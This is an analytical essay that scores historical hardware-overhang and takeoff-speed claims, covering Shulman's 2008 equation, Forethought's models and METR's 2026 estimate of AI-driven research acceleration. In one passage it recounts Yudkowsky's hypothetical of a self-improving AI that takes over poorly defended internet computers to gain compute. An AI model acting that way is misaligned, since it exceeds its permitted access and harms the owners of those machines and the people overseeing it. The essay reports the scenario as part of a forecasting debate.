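# Hardware overhang claims of 2008 to 2022, checked against what happened

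## What a hardware overhang is and how a past claim can be tested

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computing power that artificial intelligence cannot yet use fully because the right software, money or permission is missing. Suppose a team writes a program that does the work of a competent engineer and needs one machine to run. If a thousand suitable machines are already doing other work in data centres, whoever controls them can have a thousand artificial engineers within days. Had the team finished twenty years earlier, when only a single supercomputer was fast enough, there would have been one artificial engineer until somebody paid for another supercomputer.

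Between 2008 and 2022, writers on AI used this idea to forecast progress, and some based policy advice on it. Some advised advancing AI quickly, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's computing power and no single breakthrough could suddenly allow thousands of them to run. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this argument and rejects it, partly because a system that takes up the world's computing power might itself discover how to run on far less. Other writers with the same worry wanted to slow the growth of hardware instead.

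Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. They count it in chips or in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single sum or product of two numbers). A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP a second does about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, so the thousand machines in the example would take a little over three years to do 10^26. Training builds a model once, and takes far more compute than inference, which is each later use of the model. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a post from the forecasting research group AI Impacts, guessed that about 10,000 graphics processors had trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and that about eight could run it. If so, the training cluster alone could have run about 1,250 copies once training ended.

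Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It matters here because better software improves every machine already in service, while better hardware arrives only with new purchases. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, builds this difference into its equations. If software becomes twice as efficient, a thousand machines immediately do the work of two thousand. If new chips become twice as fast instead, and owners replace a fifth of their machines each year, the thousand machines do the work of only 1,200 after a year.

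Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years.

### Three definitions

The invented case follows the scenario in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. The same entry describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while suitable hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI stays rare. Daniel Kokotajlo called this a hardware "underhang" in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020). A project in that position could not instantly copy its system to other devices or quickly build an improved version.

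In July 2020, two months after OpenAI published its language model GPT-3, Andy Jones used the term differently. *Are we in an AI overhang?* defined an overhang as a situation where people have long been able to build transformative AI (AI that would remake the economy) but haven't, because nobody has realised that it is possible. They would first have to believe it was possible and then find the money. Jones therefore forecast that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger within months.

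A writer posting as hippke gave a third definition that August, in *Measuring hardware overhang*: "sufficient compute is available, but the algorithms are suboptimal". To measure the gap, hippke ran a modern chess program at the speeds of old computers. The post later moves closer to the AI Impacts definition, because hippke worries that an AI that takes a lot of compute to build but little to run could spread over many slow machines.

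Each definition amounts to a different ratio. For AI Impacts, it is the compute available when the software arrives divided by the compute one copy needs. For Jones, it is the largest training run somebody could pay for divided by the largest anybody has tried. For hippke, it is the compute today's algorithm needs for a task divided by what a better algorithm would need.

If the best program needs all thousand machines to run one copy, there is no overhang in the AI Impacts sense, because no machines are left for a second copy. There may still be a huge overhang in hippke's sense, if some undiscovered program could do the same job on ten machines. If instead a company trains its models on ten machines although it could afford a thousand, and its algorithms are already as good as they can get, Jones would find a hundredfold overhang and hippke would find none.

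These definitions lead to different forecasts. An overhang in the AI Impacts sense leads to a jump in the number of systems, none more capable than the original. If there is an overhang in Jones's sense, we should expect a more capable system soon, at a price that can be estimated in advance and without any new ideas. If hippke is right, old machines will one day do what only newer ones could do before, but the definition gives no date because nobody knows when the better algorithm will be found.

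By 2023 people were using "compute overhang" to mean different things. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post from March of that year, reports an informal poll of friends who disagreed about the term's meaning. Their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post recommends defining the term at every use or dropping it. One commenter listed seven things they used it for, including the chance that a small laboratory makes a breakthrough and the gap between the cost of building an AI and the cost of running it.

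*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the compute that infrastructure can support with the compute that a given capability requires. It counts power, cooling and networking as infrastructure, as well as chips. By that definition, processors without electricity are not available compute and would add nothing to an overhang.

### Five claims under one name

Most of what people have argued under this heading comes down to five claims.

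- The late-software claim: if the software for human-level AI comes after cheap hardware, people can copy or improve the first such system very fast.
- The old-hardware claim: better algorithms would get far more out of machines that already exist.
- The spending claim: much larger training runs are affordable now, and developers have merely not tried them.
- The catch-up claim: slowing or pausing AI while hardware improves leads to a jump when the restriction ends.
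- The unused-ability claim: existing models can do much more than users have so far drawn out of them.

The unused-ability claim is usually called "capability overhang", and it is the most popular sense of "overhang" in 2026. Ethan Mollick's *The Overhang* (2026) uses the term for the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) uses it for a gap between users, with the typical power user using about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as the typical user. If every user became a power user, the gap OpenAI describes would close, but the one Mollick describes might still be wide.

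Confusing the claims can reverse the advice drawn from them. Under the catch-up claim, slowing AI makes an overhang grow, because chips accumulate while AI is held back. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argued that slowing model improvement would shrink the overhangs facing the leading laboratories, including the capability overhang. The two positions are compatible because Thompson is writing about models that can do more than people yet use them for, and a pause gives users time to catch up.

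### Scoring an old claim

A past claim deserves credit only after five questions.

1. Who made it, when, and in what words?
2. What observation would have counted for it, and what against?
3. Did its condition ever come about?
4. Were the direction, the size and the timing right?
5. Did it beat the trend baseline, the forecast that anybody could have made by extending the existing trend?

The second question needs an answer before anyone looks at the record. For example, *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post written in August 2023 and published the next year, treats the AI chip shortage at the time of writing as very strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause. It argues that chipmakers could not keep up even in a boom, so they would surely build less if a pause cut demand. A commenter asked whether the shortage was instead evidence for a jump, since faster chips would keep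 arriving during the pause and buyers would be waiting for them. Both readings are reasonable, so the shortage cannot resolve the disagreement unless both sides agreed beforehand what it would mean.

The table fixes the observations for each claim.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Late-software | Soon after the first human-level system, its owners run a great many copies or improve it within months | The first system takes up most of the suitable hardware and stays rare |
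| Old-hardware | New software on unchanged machines matches what once took far larger ones, sooner than the trend implies | Gains keep to the trend, or depend on new chips |
| Spending | Developers multiply the largest training run within the stated time, using money and chips already to hand | Growth keeps its earlier pace, or shortages of chips or data hold it back |
| Catch-up | After a restriction ends, capability returns to where it would have been | Progress resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause |
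| Unused-ability | Users get much more from a model that its developer has not retrained | Large gains come only with new models |

A 2023 AI Impacts post presents both outcomes as simplified models and places the truth "somewhere in the middle", so the row for the catch-up claim gives a partial score for a partial catch-up.

Claims most often fail on the trend baseline, because they predict no more than existing trends would deliver. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year and that better algorithms roughly triple the performance obtained from each operation every year. Together, these make a fixed budget go about 3.9 times as far each year. Suppose a forecaster predicts that better algorithms will make today's chips a hundred times more useful. At threefold a year, the trend alone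 would make this come true in a little over four years. To earn credit, the forecaster would have to predict that the gain will come in one year or all at once, or identify a particular obstacle that is holding it back. The baseline must also come from the forecaster's own time. Somebody writing in 2008 could extend only the trends then visible, so a rate that researchers estimated in 2024 is not a fair baseline for that forecast.

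### Three traps

Any algorithmic advance reveals an overhang in hindsight. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, gives an example. In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US president reported that a standard production-planning problem had become 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The entry, most of which dates to October 2012 according to LessWrong's edit log, takes this as a clear case of new methods making better use of available computing power. It is one in hindsight, but we can't tell from this example whether there was a store of untapped computing power or just ordinary research. A factor of 43,000 spread evenly over fifteen years is about a doubling every year, which steady progress could also produce.

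A reader who later reviewed *Measuring hardware overhang* praised it for pointing out that the idea of algorithmic progress implies an overhang. That is a reason to worry about the concept, because if every improvement proves an overhang, predicting one only means predicting that somebody will improve something. *Taboo “compute overhang”* makes the same complaint about the claim that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. It argues that this claim is close to empty, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. A commenter there suggested a version that could turn out false, which is that one or a few easily found insights would let somebody build such an AI with much less compute than the largest training runs use.

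Explanations of the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 have the same problem. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Steve Newman attributes the pace of change partly to an overhang of chip factories, digital text and office work already done on computers, and reports that the supply of AI compute has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. This is a persuasive account of what happened, but it doesn't count as a successful forecast because Newman named the overhang after the boom. Much of the growth in compute also came from new chips, so what was already available in 2022 was mostly the capacity to make them.

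Claims about human-level AI stay untested until it arrives. The late-software claim is conditional, so until its condition is met, the lack of an explosion is not evidence against it, and impressive new models do not confirm it. Mollick reported in September 2026 that the newest systems reliably do weeks' worth of human work when people guide them properly. That is close enough to the condition to make parts of the claim checkable, though the claim describes a system that doesn't need a guide. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 post, argues that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run on the order of a million copies of it, and that takeoff would be faster as a result. Anyone can recalculate the number of copies for the chips and models of 2026, but the claim about takeoff speed is still untested.

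People remember vivid claims better than dull ones. They are more likely to remember "a hundred times larger, within months" than the seven possible obstacles that Jones listed in the same post. The underhang, in which the first powerful AI is expensive and rare, is also easy to forget because it is less dramatic. A reader who collects only the forecasts that people still quote will therefore find too many bold ones and, if one came true, will be tempted to credit the theory behind it. Scoring the whole text, including its hedges, and scoring the dull forecast for every year without a jump would partly correct this bias.

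## The early argument: software that arrives late on abundant hardware

Carl Shulman put the late-software claim into an equation in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008), published on 22 November 2008. It was a guest post in a blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Shulman wrote about brain emulations, programs that reproduce a person's scanned brain closely enough to do that person's job, but the reasoning applies to any software that can do research.

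Shulman imagined a billion-dollar project with thousands of scientists and engineers. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the project can staff its research with emulations. It can run one at high speed until it has caught up on an unfamiliar field, then copy it many times, so hardware replaces skilled people as the scarce resource. Shulman thought that if a government gave the project a large share of the country's server farms, many millions of copies could start work immediately.

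### The equation

Shulman used three quantities.

- s is the stock of knowledge: the researcher-years spent so far on improving the emulations.
- h is the amount of hardware the project has.
- e is efficiency: the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Multiplying h by e gives the number of researchers at work. Each adds one researcher-year to the stock s every year, so ds/dt = h·e(s). Efficiency e depends on s because the researchers are working on the software that runs them. Shulman held h fixed in the short run, so any acceleration has to come from better software.

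He didn't specify e(s), and a commenter under the post asked for an explanation of the passage in equations. The simplest choice is to make e proportional to s^a, so that doubling the stock of knowledge multiplies efficiency by 2^a. Then ds/dt = k·h·s^a, where k is a constant, and the outcome depends on the exponent a.

If a is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before. With a = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long, and knowledge eventually grows roughly as the square of time.

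If a equals 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time of 0.69/(k·h). *Why AI may not foom*, a later post on self-improving AI, starts from this case and predicts that an AI on hardware that is twice as fast will find upgrades twice as fast.

If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the doubling times add up to a finite total, so the formula gives infinite knowledge on a definite date. No physical system can reach infinite knowledge, so the sensible reading is that growth accelerates until it meets a limit the equation leaves out.

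Suppose the project has 10,000 researcher-years behind it and enough hardware to run 10,000 emulated researchers at the start.

| Exponent a | First doubling of knowledge | Ten doublings | Ten doublings with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 62 years | 6.2 years |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | 8.3 months |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 23 months | 2.3 months |

The first column of times shows why an intelligence explosion could be hard to spot early. The three projects reach their first doubling within three months of each other, although one of them takes six decades to do what another does in two years.

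The last column shows the effect of an overhang. Because h multiplies the whole right-hand side, ten times more hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, whatever the value of a, so the doubling time falls to a tenth. But a process that was slowing down with less hardware still slows down.

Shulman wrote that steady doubling needs e to be "a very specific function of s", and a different one for each value of h. This is right if the pace is fixed in advance. Efficiency grows by a constant percentage only if e is a straight-line function of s, and the growth rate is then the slope of that line times h. For example, to double efficiency every two years, a project with ten times the hardware would need a tenth of the slope. But if any steady pace will do, the claim about h is wrong, because a = 1 gives steady doubling at every value of h.

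Growth can also look exponential when a is only close to 1. With a = 1.1, the tenth doubling takes a little over half as long as the first, and with a = 0.9 it takes almost twice as long. Over three or four doublings, with noisy data, either would look like steady exponential growth.

Shulman also concluded, more strongly, that diminishing returns may consume the gains when the hardware base is small, while a large base produces an intelligence explosion. If a is constant, his equation has no such threshold unless some loss is added to it. For example, if a tenth of the project's knowledge went out of date every year and a were 1, a small project would shrink and a large one would grow. Without such a loss, the threshold is only practical, because 62 years is too slow for anyone to call an explosion and 6.2 years might not be.

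### Hardware ahead of theory

Ten days after Shulman's post, Yudkowsky published "Hard Takeoff", later reprinted with the rest of the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky's post contains two arguments about hardware.

In the first scenario, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more. Yudkowsky supposed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make it only ten times faster, which would cut the fifty years to five, still a slow takeoff. The speedup would be far larger under Shulman's equation, in which speed is proportional to hardware.

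Yudkowsky expected the rest to come from feedback, since every later improvement would apply to ten thousand times as much hardware. He compared the AI to a pile of uranium that goes from subcritical to supercritical when somebody adds more. But uranium has a critical mass because neutrons escape from a small pile before they can split another atom. For the comparison to hold, an AI would need a similar loss, which Shulman's equation doesn't include and Yudkowsky didn't identify.

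Yudkowsky's second argument is closer to the late-software claim. Processors in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected that the brain works in parallel mainly to make up for being so slow, and that a mid-sized cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person. He wrote that hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that getting AI right could cause a sudden jolt, and he called this a subtler sort of hardware overhang. Today's language models write faster than people, but they depend on massive parallelism, which he had thought was mostly a workaround for slow neurons.

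Yudkowsky doubted that mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff and made only a qualitative forecast. He expected self-improvement to either peter out or explode, because a smooth takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. The arithmetic above makes this less convincing, since any exponent near 1 gives years of fairly smooth growth, and he did not estimate the exponent. He also gave no date or size for the forecast, so little of it can be checked against what happened.

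Hanson's objections to Shulman were mostly economic. He argued that a project that can run engineers cheaply could also rent them out, so it gives up rent on each engineer it keeps. Skill at making emulations would make the project rich, but other rich firms could invest in research too. Yudkowsky replied that the project gets its researchers wholesale while everyone else pays retail, and that this advantage grows over time. Hanson answered that if buying from yourself saved so much money, firms would form huge cooperatives to do it, but conglomerates usually become more efficient when broken up. Shulman responded that only the project knows how to make cheap emulations, so it gets far more research for its money than anyone else and would lose that advantage by selling the technology.

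This part of the dispute is about who gains. If Hanson is right and the emulations spread through the economy, h in the equation becomes everybody's hardware, and total progress might be just as fast. His views on e(s) matter more for takeoff speed. He expected researchers to find several orders of magnitude of efficiency easily at first, but expected further gains to soon become hard, which means that a starts high and falls.

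Hanson also cited a real attempt to build tools that improve tools. Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968, set out to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of users and builders. The case is real-world evidence, but one failure doesn't settle the matter, particularly as Engelbart's tools could not do research by themselves.

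Hanson turned this into a rule in "Test Near, Apply Far", published the day after "Hard Takeoff". He argued that a new theory should prove useful on familiar cases before anyone relies on it to predict the distant future. Yudkowsky asked how such a rule would have worked for the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that observers who knew only the Earth's earlier history might not have had enough evidence to anticipate it.

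On the same day as Shulman's post, the economist James Miller described the opposite case, an underhang. He argued that hardware and software can substitute for each other, so somebody would build the first emulation as soon as a vast amount of hardware made it possible. A group with $300 million could rent off-peak time on roughly $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours, and the emulation might think at a tenth of human speed. Everyone would then have years of warning while costs fell, although Miller feared that governments would use those years to race.

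### Early and soft, or late and sharp

In October 2010 Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented a more careful version at a conference in Munich. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* began with an argument that they found in several earlier writers. According to this argument, hardware will soon match the brain cheaply, human-level software will follow within two decades, and so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. The second step is weak because people can have cheap hardware without knowing how to write the program.

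Sandberg (2010) summarised the talk the next day in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine a project can afford. That leaves little hardware for copies, so the intelligence explosion can initially grow only as fast as the hardware supply. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will keep improving past the level needed, and when the last insight arrives, the project can run many copies at once, or a faster or bigger version.

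The size of the overhang depends on the delay. If the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives ten years late, the budget that would originally have run one copy can run 32. After a twenty-year delay it can run about 1,000, and after thirty years about 33,000.

So an optimist about software should expect human-level AI to come early and the takeoff to start gently, while a pessimist should expect human-level AI to come late and the takeoff to be sharp. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. This challenged sceptics of the time, who often saw slow software progress as a reason not to worry.

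The conditional holds up well as arithmetic about the number of copies. It is weaker on the speed of progress because of Sandberg's own explanation of why software might be late. He reported that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable leap in machine intelligence. He took this as a sign of serial bottlenecks, where each step has to wait for the one before it. On that view, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

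In Shulman's 2008 equation, the two teams are equal because both put in 10,000 researcher-years. If Sandberg was right about the bottlenecks, a million AI researchers would face them too. They could think faster than people, which would shorten some steps, but they would still have to wait for experimental results. A pessimist about software can therefore coherently expect a late but fairly smooth takeoff, with a sudden jump in the number of researchers and a much smaller one in what they discover.

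Capable models could also arrive in two other ways. Hardware might stop getting cheaper before the software is ready. Or software might improve gradually, with developers using all the hardware they can get at each stage, so that no unused stock builds up. Because the argument is conditional, it can't establish whether hardware was in fact idle when capable models arrived. That has to be checked against the historical record.

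Sandberg thought that in the sharp case, societies would be unprepared and the leading project would be tempted to skimp on safety. He therefore suggested removing the software obstacles sooner, if anyone could, or bringing forward brain emulation, which he expected to be limited by hardware. He also raised the possibility of slowing Moore's law. But he acknowledged that emulation would have the same problem if neuroscience turned out to be the last obstacle, because hardware would accumulate in the meantime.

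### A name and a fraction

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), called the situation a "computing overhang". Their scenario is the pessimist's branch of the 2010 argument, where computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms prove extremely hard to find. They stressed that AIs could then copy themselves across the existing hardware until they outnumbered people. This made the idea easier to picture but added no new reason to expect software to be late.

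Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) generalised the argument. In his formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power (the amount of skilled effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). Shulman's equation is a special case in which optimisation power is h·e, the number of researchers at work, and recalcitrance is the number of researcher-years needed to raise efficiency by one unit. A hardware overhang temporarily lowers recalcitrance because adding machines is an easy way to improve the system.

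Bostrom also described a content overhang, the stock of human writing that an AI could absorb once it learned to read well. This is now a less plausible source of sudden gains at human level, because developers used most of that stock early, training language models on much of the public internet while the models were still weak. Similarly, if extra machines can make up for mediocre software, a developer has good reason to buy them long before its system reaches human level.

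According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Bostrom was unsure about the speed of takeoff but found a transition of days or weeks plausible. Getting a speed from his fraction requires an estimate of how recalcitrance changes as the system improves, which is the same unknown as a.

Later modellers kept the argument's structure and tried to estimate its quantities. *Takeoff speeds report*, which accompanies a detailed model of AI automation, credits Shulman with introducing many of its core ideas.

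### Research also needs compute for experiments

In Shulman's equation, hardware only runs researchers, but AI researchers also use it to test ideas by training models and seeing how well they do. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run a million AI researchers. If it uses all the chips for that, none are left for experiments. If it sets half aside for experiments, each researcher gets a tiny share, and the researchers will have far more ideas than they can test. This is the main objection to the claim that copying leads quickly to better AI, and it would hold even if the overhang were enormous.

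The research group Forethought examined this idea in two papers. The first, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), considers what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. Forethought identifies two obstacles: fixed compute limits the number of experiments, and training each new generation of models could take months. It argues that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs need less compute. If that continues, the same chips can run more experiments every year, and training runs can become shorter.

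This weakens the objection but does not remove it. For instance, researchers may use the savings to run larger experiments if some ideas only prove useful at the scale of the best current models.

The second paper, published in August 2025, treats labour and experiment compute as separate inputs to research. Its crucial assumption is the elasticity of substitution between them, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. Forethought sets it to 1. At that value, extra labour always helps, though each addition helps less than the one before.

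Suppose labour and compute count equally, and AI multiplies the labour by 900 while compute stays the same. Total research input rises 30-fold if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, but if it is one half, the input less than doubles, however much more labour is added. If the true value is close to 1, the old argument still holds in a weaker form. If it is well below 1, running AI researchers on a vast stock of hardware produces a single modest speed-up, and then research stalls for lack of experiments.

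Forethought's factor of 900 comes from defining full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It expects this to make software progress about 8 times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32. There is little evidence for this estimate. Five AI researchers gave estimates between 2 and 20 for the speed-up in overall AI progress, with an average of about 5. Researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them by only 40%, which suggests that they could work around a shortage. But in a laboratory full of AI researchers, each one might have only a thousandth of the compute that a human researcher has now.

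Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on a parameter called r, which has the same role as a in Shulman's equation. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after accounting for the shortage of experiment compute and for AI systems becoming more capable.

The range of these values leaves the outcome of the worked example very uncertain. Ten doublings of knowledge take 3.75 years with a value of 1.2, about 105 years with 0.4, and less than five months with 3.6. In its own simulations, Forethought caps how efficient software can become so that they never reach infinity. It concludes that there is about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten, but says it doesn't put much faith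 in the specific numbers.

Both papers hold hardware fixed after automation, as Shulman did. The overhang comes from their starting assumption that there are enough chips to run 30 fast AI systems per researcher.

### The first measurements

Until 2026, people had only modelled the feedback from AI to AI research or asked researchers to guess at it. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an attempt to measure it inside a company. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

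*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

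METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Estimates of algorithmic progress were among the things METR saw but could not describe, and a test of Shulman's equation would need those figures most.

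Still, there are reasons to take the result seriously. Anthropic had already said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

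METR had been more skeptical earlier in the year. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. It also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Such an acceleration had apparently happened by November.

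The measurement supports the first half of the model, that better AI speeds up AI research. In 2008 that was a conjecture, and Engelbart's team was the nearest real case. Hanson had asked for this sort of test. The effect is also large enough to show up in the results, not just in how busy researchers are. Thomas Kwa of METR had argued in July that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merged each day implied that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

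It gives much less support to the second half, the claim that the feedback grows stronger with each round. A doubling of speed is compatible with any value of a. In Shulman's equation, a laboratory doubles its speed by running twice as many AI researchers, even if returns are falling steeply. The finding about training compute doesn't exclude this, because h stands for the compute that runs the researchers. The three projects in the table also looked almost the same at a single doubling.

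METR's measurement doesn't settle the objection about experiments either. If a shortage of experiment compute already blocked all progress, AI help would have made no difference, so the result counts against the most extreme version of the objection. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But a twofold gain is also about the most that extra labour could produce under the pessimistic elasticity of one half.

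METR's figure is puzzling when compared with Forethought's. Forethought assumed that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. If compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have tripled for the overall pace to double. A tripling is already within the range of 2 to 32 that Forethought gave for complete automation, yet METR found that AI couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Perhaps partial automation is more powerful than Forethought's model implies. Software may also have contributed more than half of the earlier progress, in which case a smaller increase would be enough, or the benchmarks may overstate the change.

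Anthropic's speed-up came from people working with AI tools that improved over many months, not from copies of a system that could replace them, so it is evidence about the feedback loop but hardly any about an overhang. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR (2026), who modeled the same loop with seven other economists, said in July that the most uncertain link was how much the rate of algorithmic progress rises as AI becomes more capable. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, or one that fades for lack of data, compute or experiments. To tell these apart, researchers would have to see whether successive doublings keep taking less time while staff and compute stay about the same.

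## Was there spare hardware when capable models arrived?

Shulman's equation and the models that followed it assume that a large stock of hardware will be available to run the new software. Nobody could check that assumption in 2008. By the end of 2026, there was a record of how much compute developers used to train and run capable models, and of what they paid to get more.

### From one training run to thousands of copies

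Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so each token takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Training takes about three times as much per token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust every parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so training took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

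The compute used to train GPT-3 could have generated roughly 900 billion tokens, a figure found by dividing the training total by the compute needed to generate one token. If the training took 30 days, the same cluster could generate 30 billion tokens a day, about as many as 350,000 people each producing one token a second around the clock.

Model size cancels out of this calculation, because a model with twice as many parameters takes twice as much computation per token both to train and to run. The number of copies depends only on the amount of training text and the length of training. A developer that spent three months training a model on 30 trillion tokens could then run the equivalent of nearly 12 million of these round-the-clock writers on the same machines.

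The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out in a 2020 online discussion of GPT-3 that anyone with the hardware to train a powerful network can run thousands of copies of it as soon as training ends. Gwern called this the "neural net overhang". Another commenter found the high cost of training reassuring, since it would stop a network from quickly retraining itself into something better. Gwern replied that retraining is often unnecessary. A large network can pick up a new task from a few examples, and its owners can use it to train smaller models that sometimes cost a hundredth as much to run.

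### Why the real number is smaller

The figure of 350,000 assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, but running it is less efficient, mainly because of memory access. During training, chips process many tokens at once. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again at every step.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses Kimi K2.6 as an example. This Chinese model has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips takes about 0.9 milliseconds to fetch the parameters, whether it serves one user or several hundred, so operators serve many users together. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the rack can handle about 870 users at a time before arithmetic becomes a tighter limit than memory.

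This helps explain why counts of copies differ so much. The estimate of 1,250 copies of GPT-4 on its training cluster counts each set of eight processors as one copy. If each set can handle several hundred conversations at once, the cluster can handle hundreds of thousands.

The simple arithmetic implies that the rack in the example should generate about 11 million tokens a second. Epoch AI calibrated its performance model against real measurements and estimated about 400,000, 28 times lower. Part of the gap exists because the language model has to process eight input tokens for every token it generates, and part because the chips moved data at only about 30% of their rated speed.

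Longer inputs make the shortfall much worse. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, the newest in wide use at the end of 2025, could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000.

### Longer reasoning and agents

Changes in how models work have reduced the number of copies further. GPT-3 began its answer immediately, but since late 2024 leading models have written long chains of reasoning first. Agents, which carry out a task in many steps using software tools, must also keep a growing record of their work in memory. According to data cited by Epoch AI, the average request had about 6,000 tokens of input, while the average from a coding agent had about 25,000. Long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens.

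Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens into work using METR's tests of how well models do software tasks. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in the same eight hours.

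These figures greatly reduce the original estimate for GPT-3's training cluster.

| Tokens needed for one worker | Workers the cluster could run |
|---|---|
| 86,400 a day, as in the simple calculation | 350,000 |
| 240,000 a day, the speed of human thought | 125,000 |
| 800,000 to 8 million a day, like GPT-5 | 3,750 to 37,500 |
| The same, on chips that write 28 times fewer tokens | 130 to 1,300 |

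The lower rows are only illustrative, because GPT-3 couldn't do these tasks however long it wrote, and the factor of 28 comes from newer chips and a different model. Still, even 130 workers is far more than in an underhang, where a developer can run only one.

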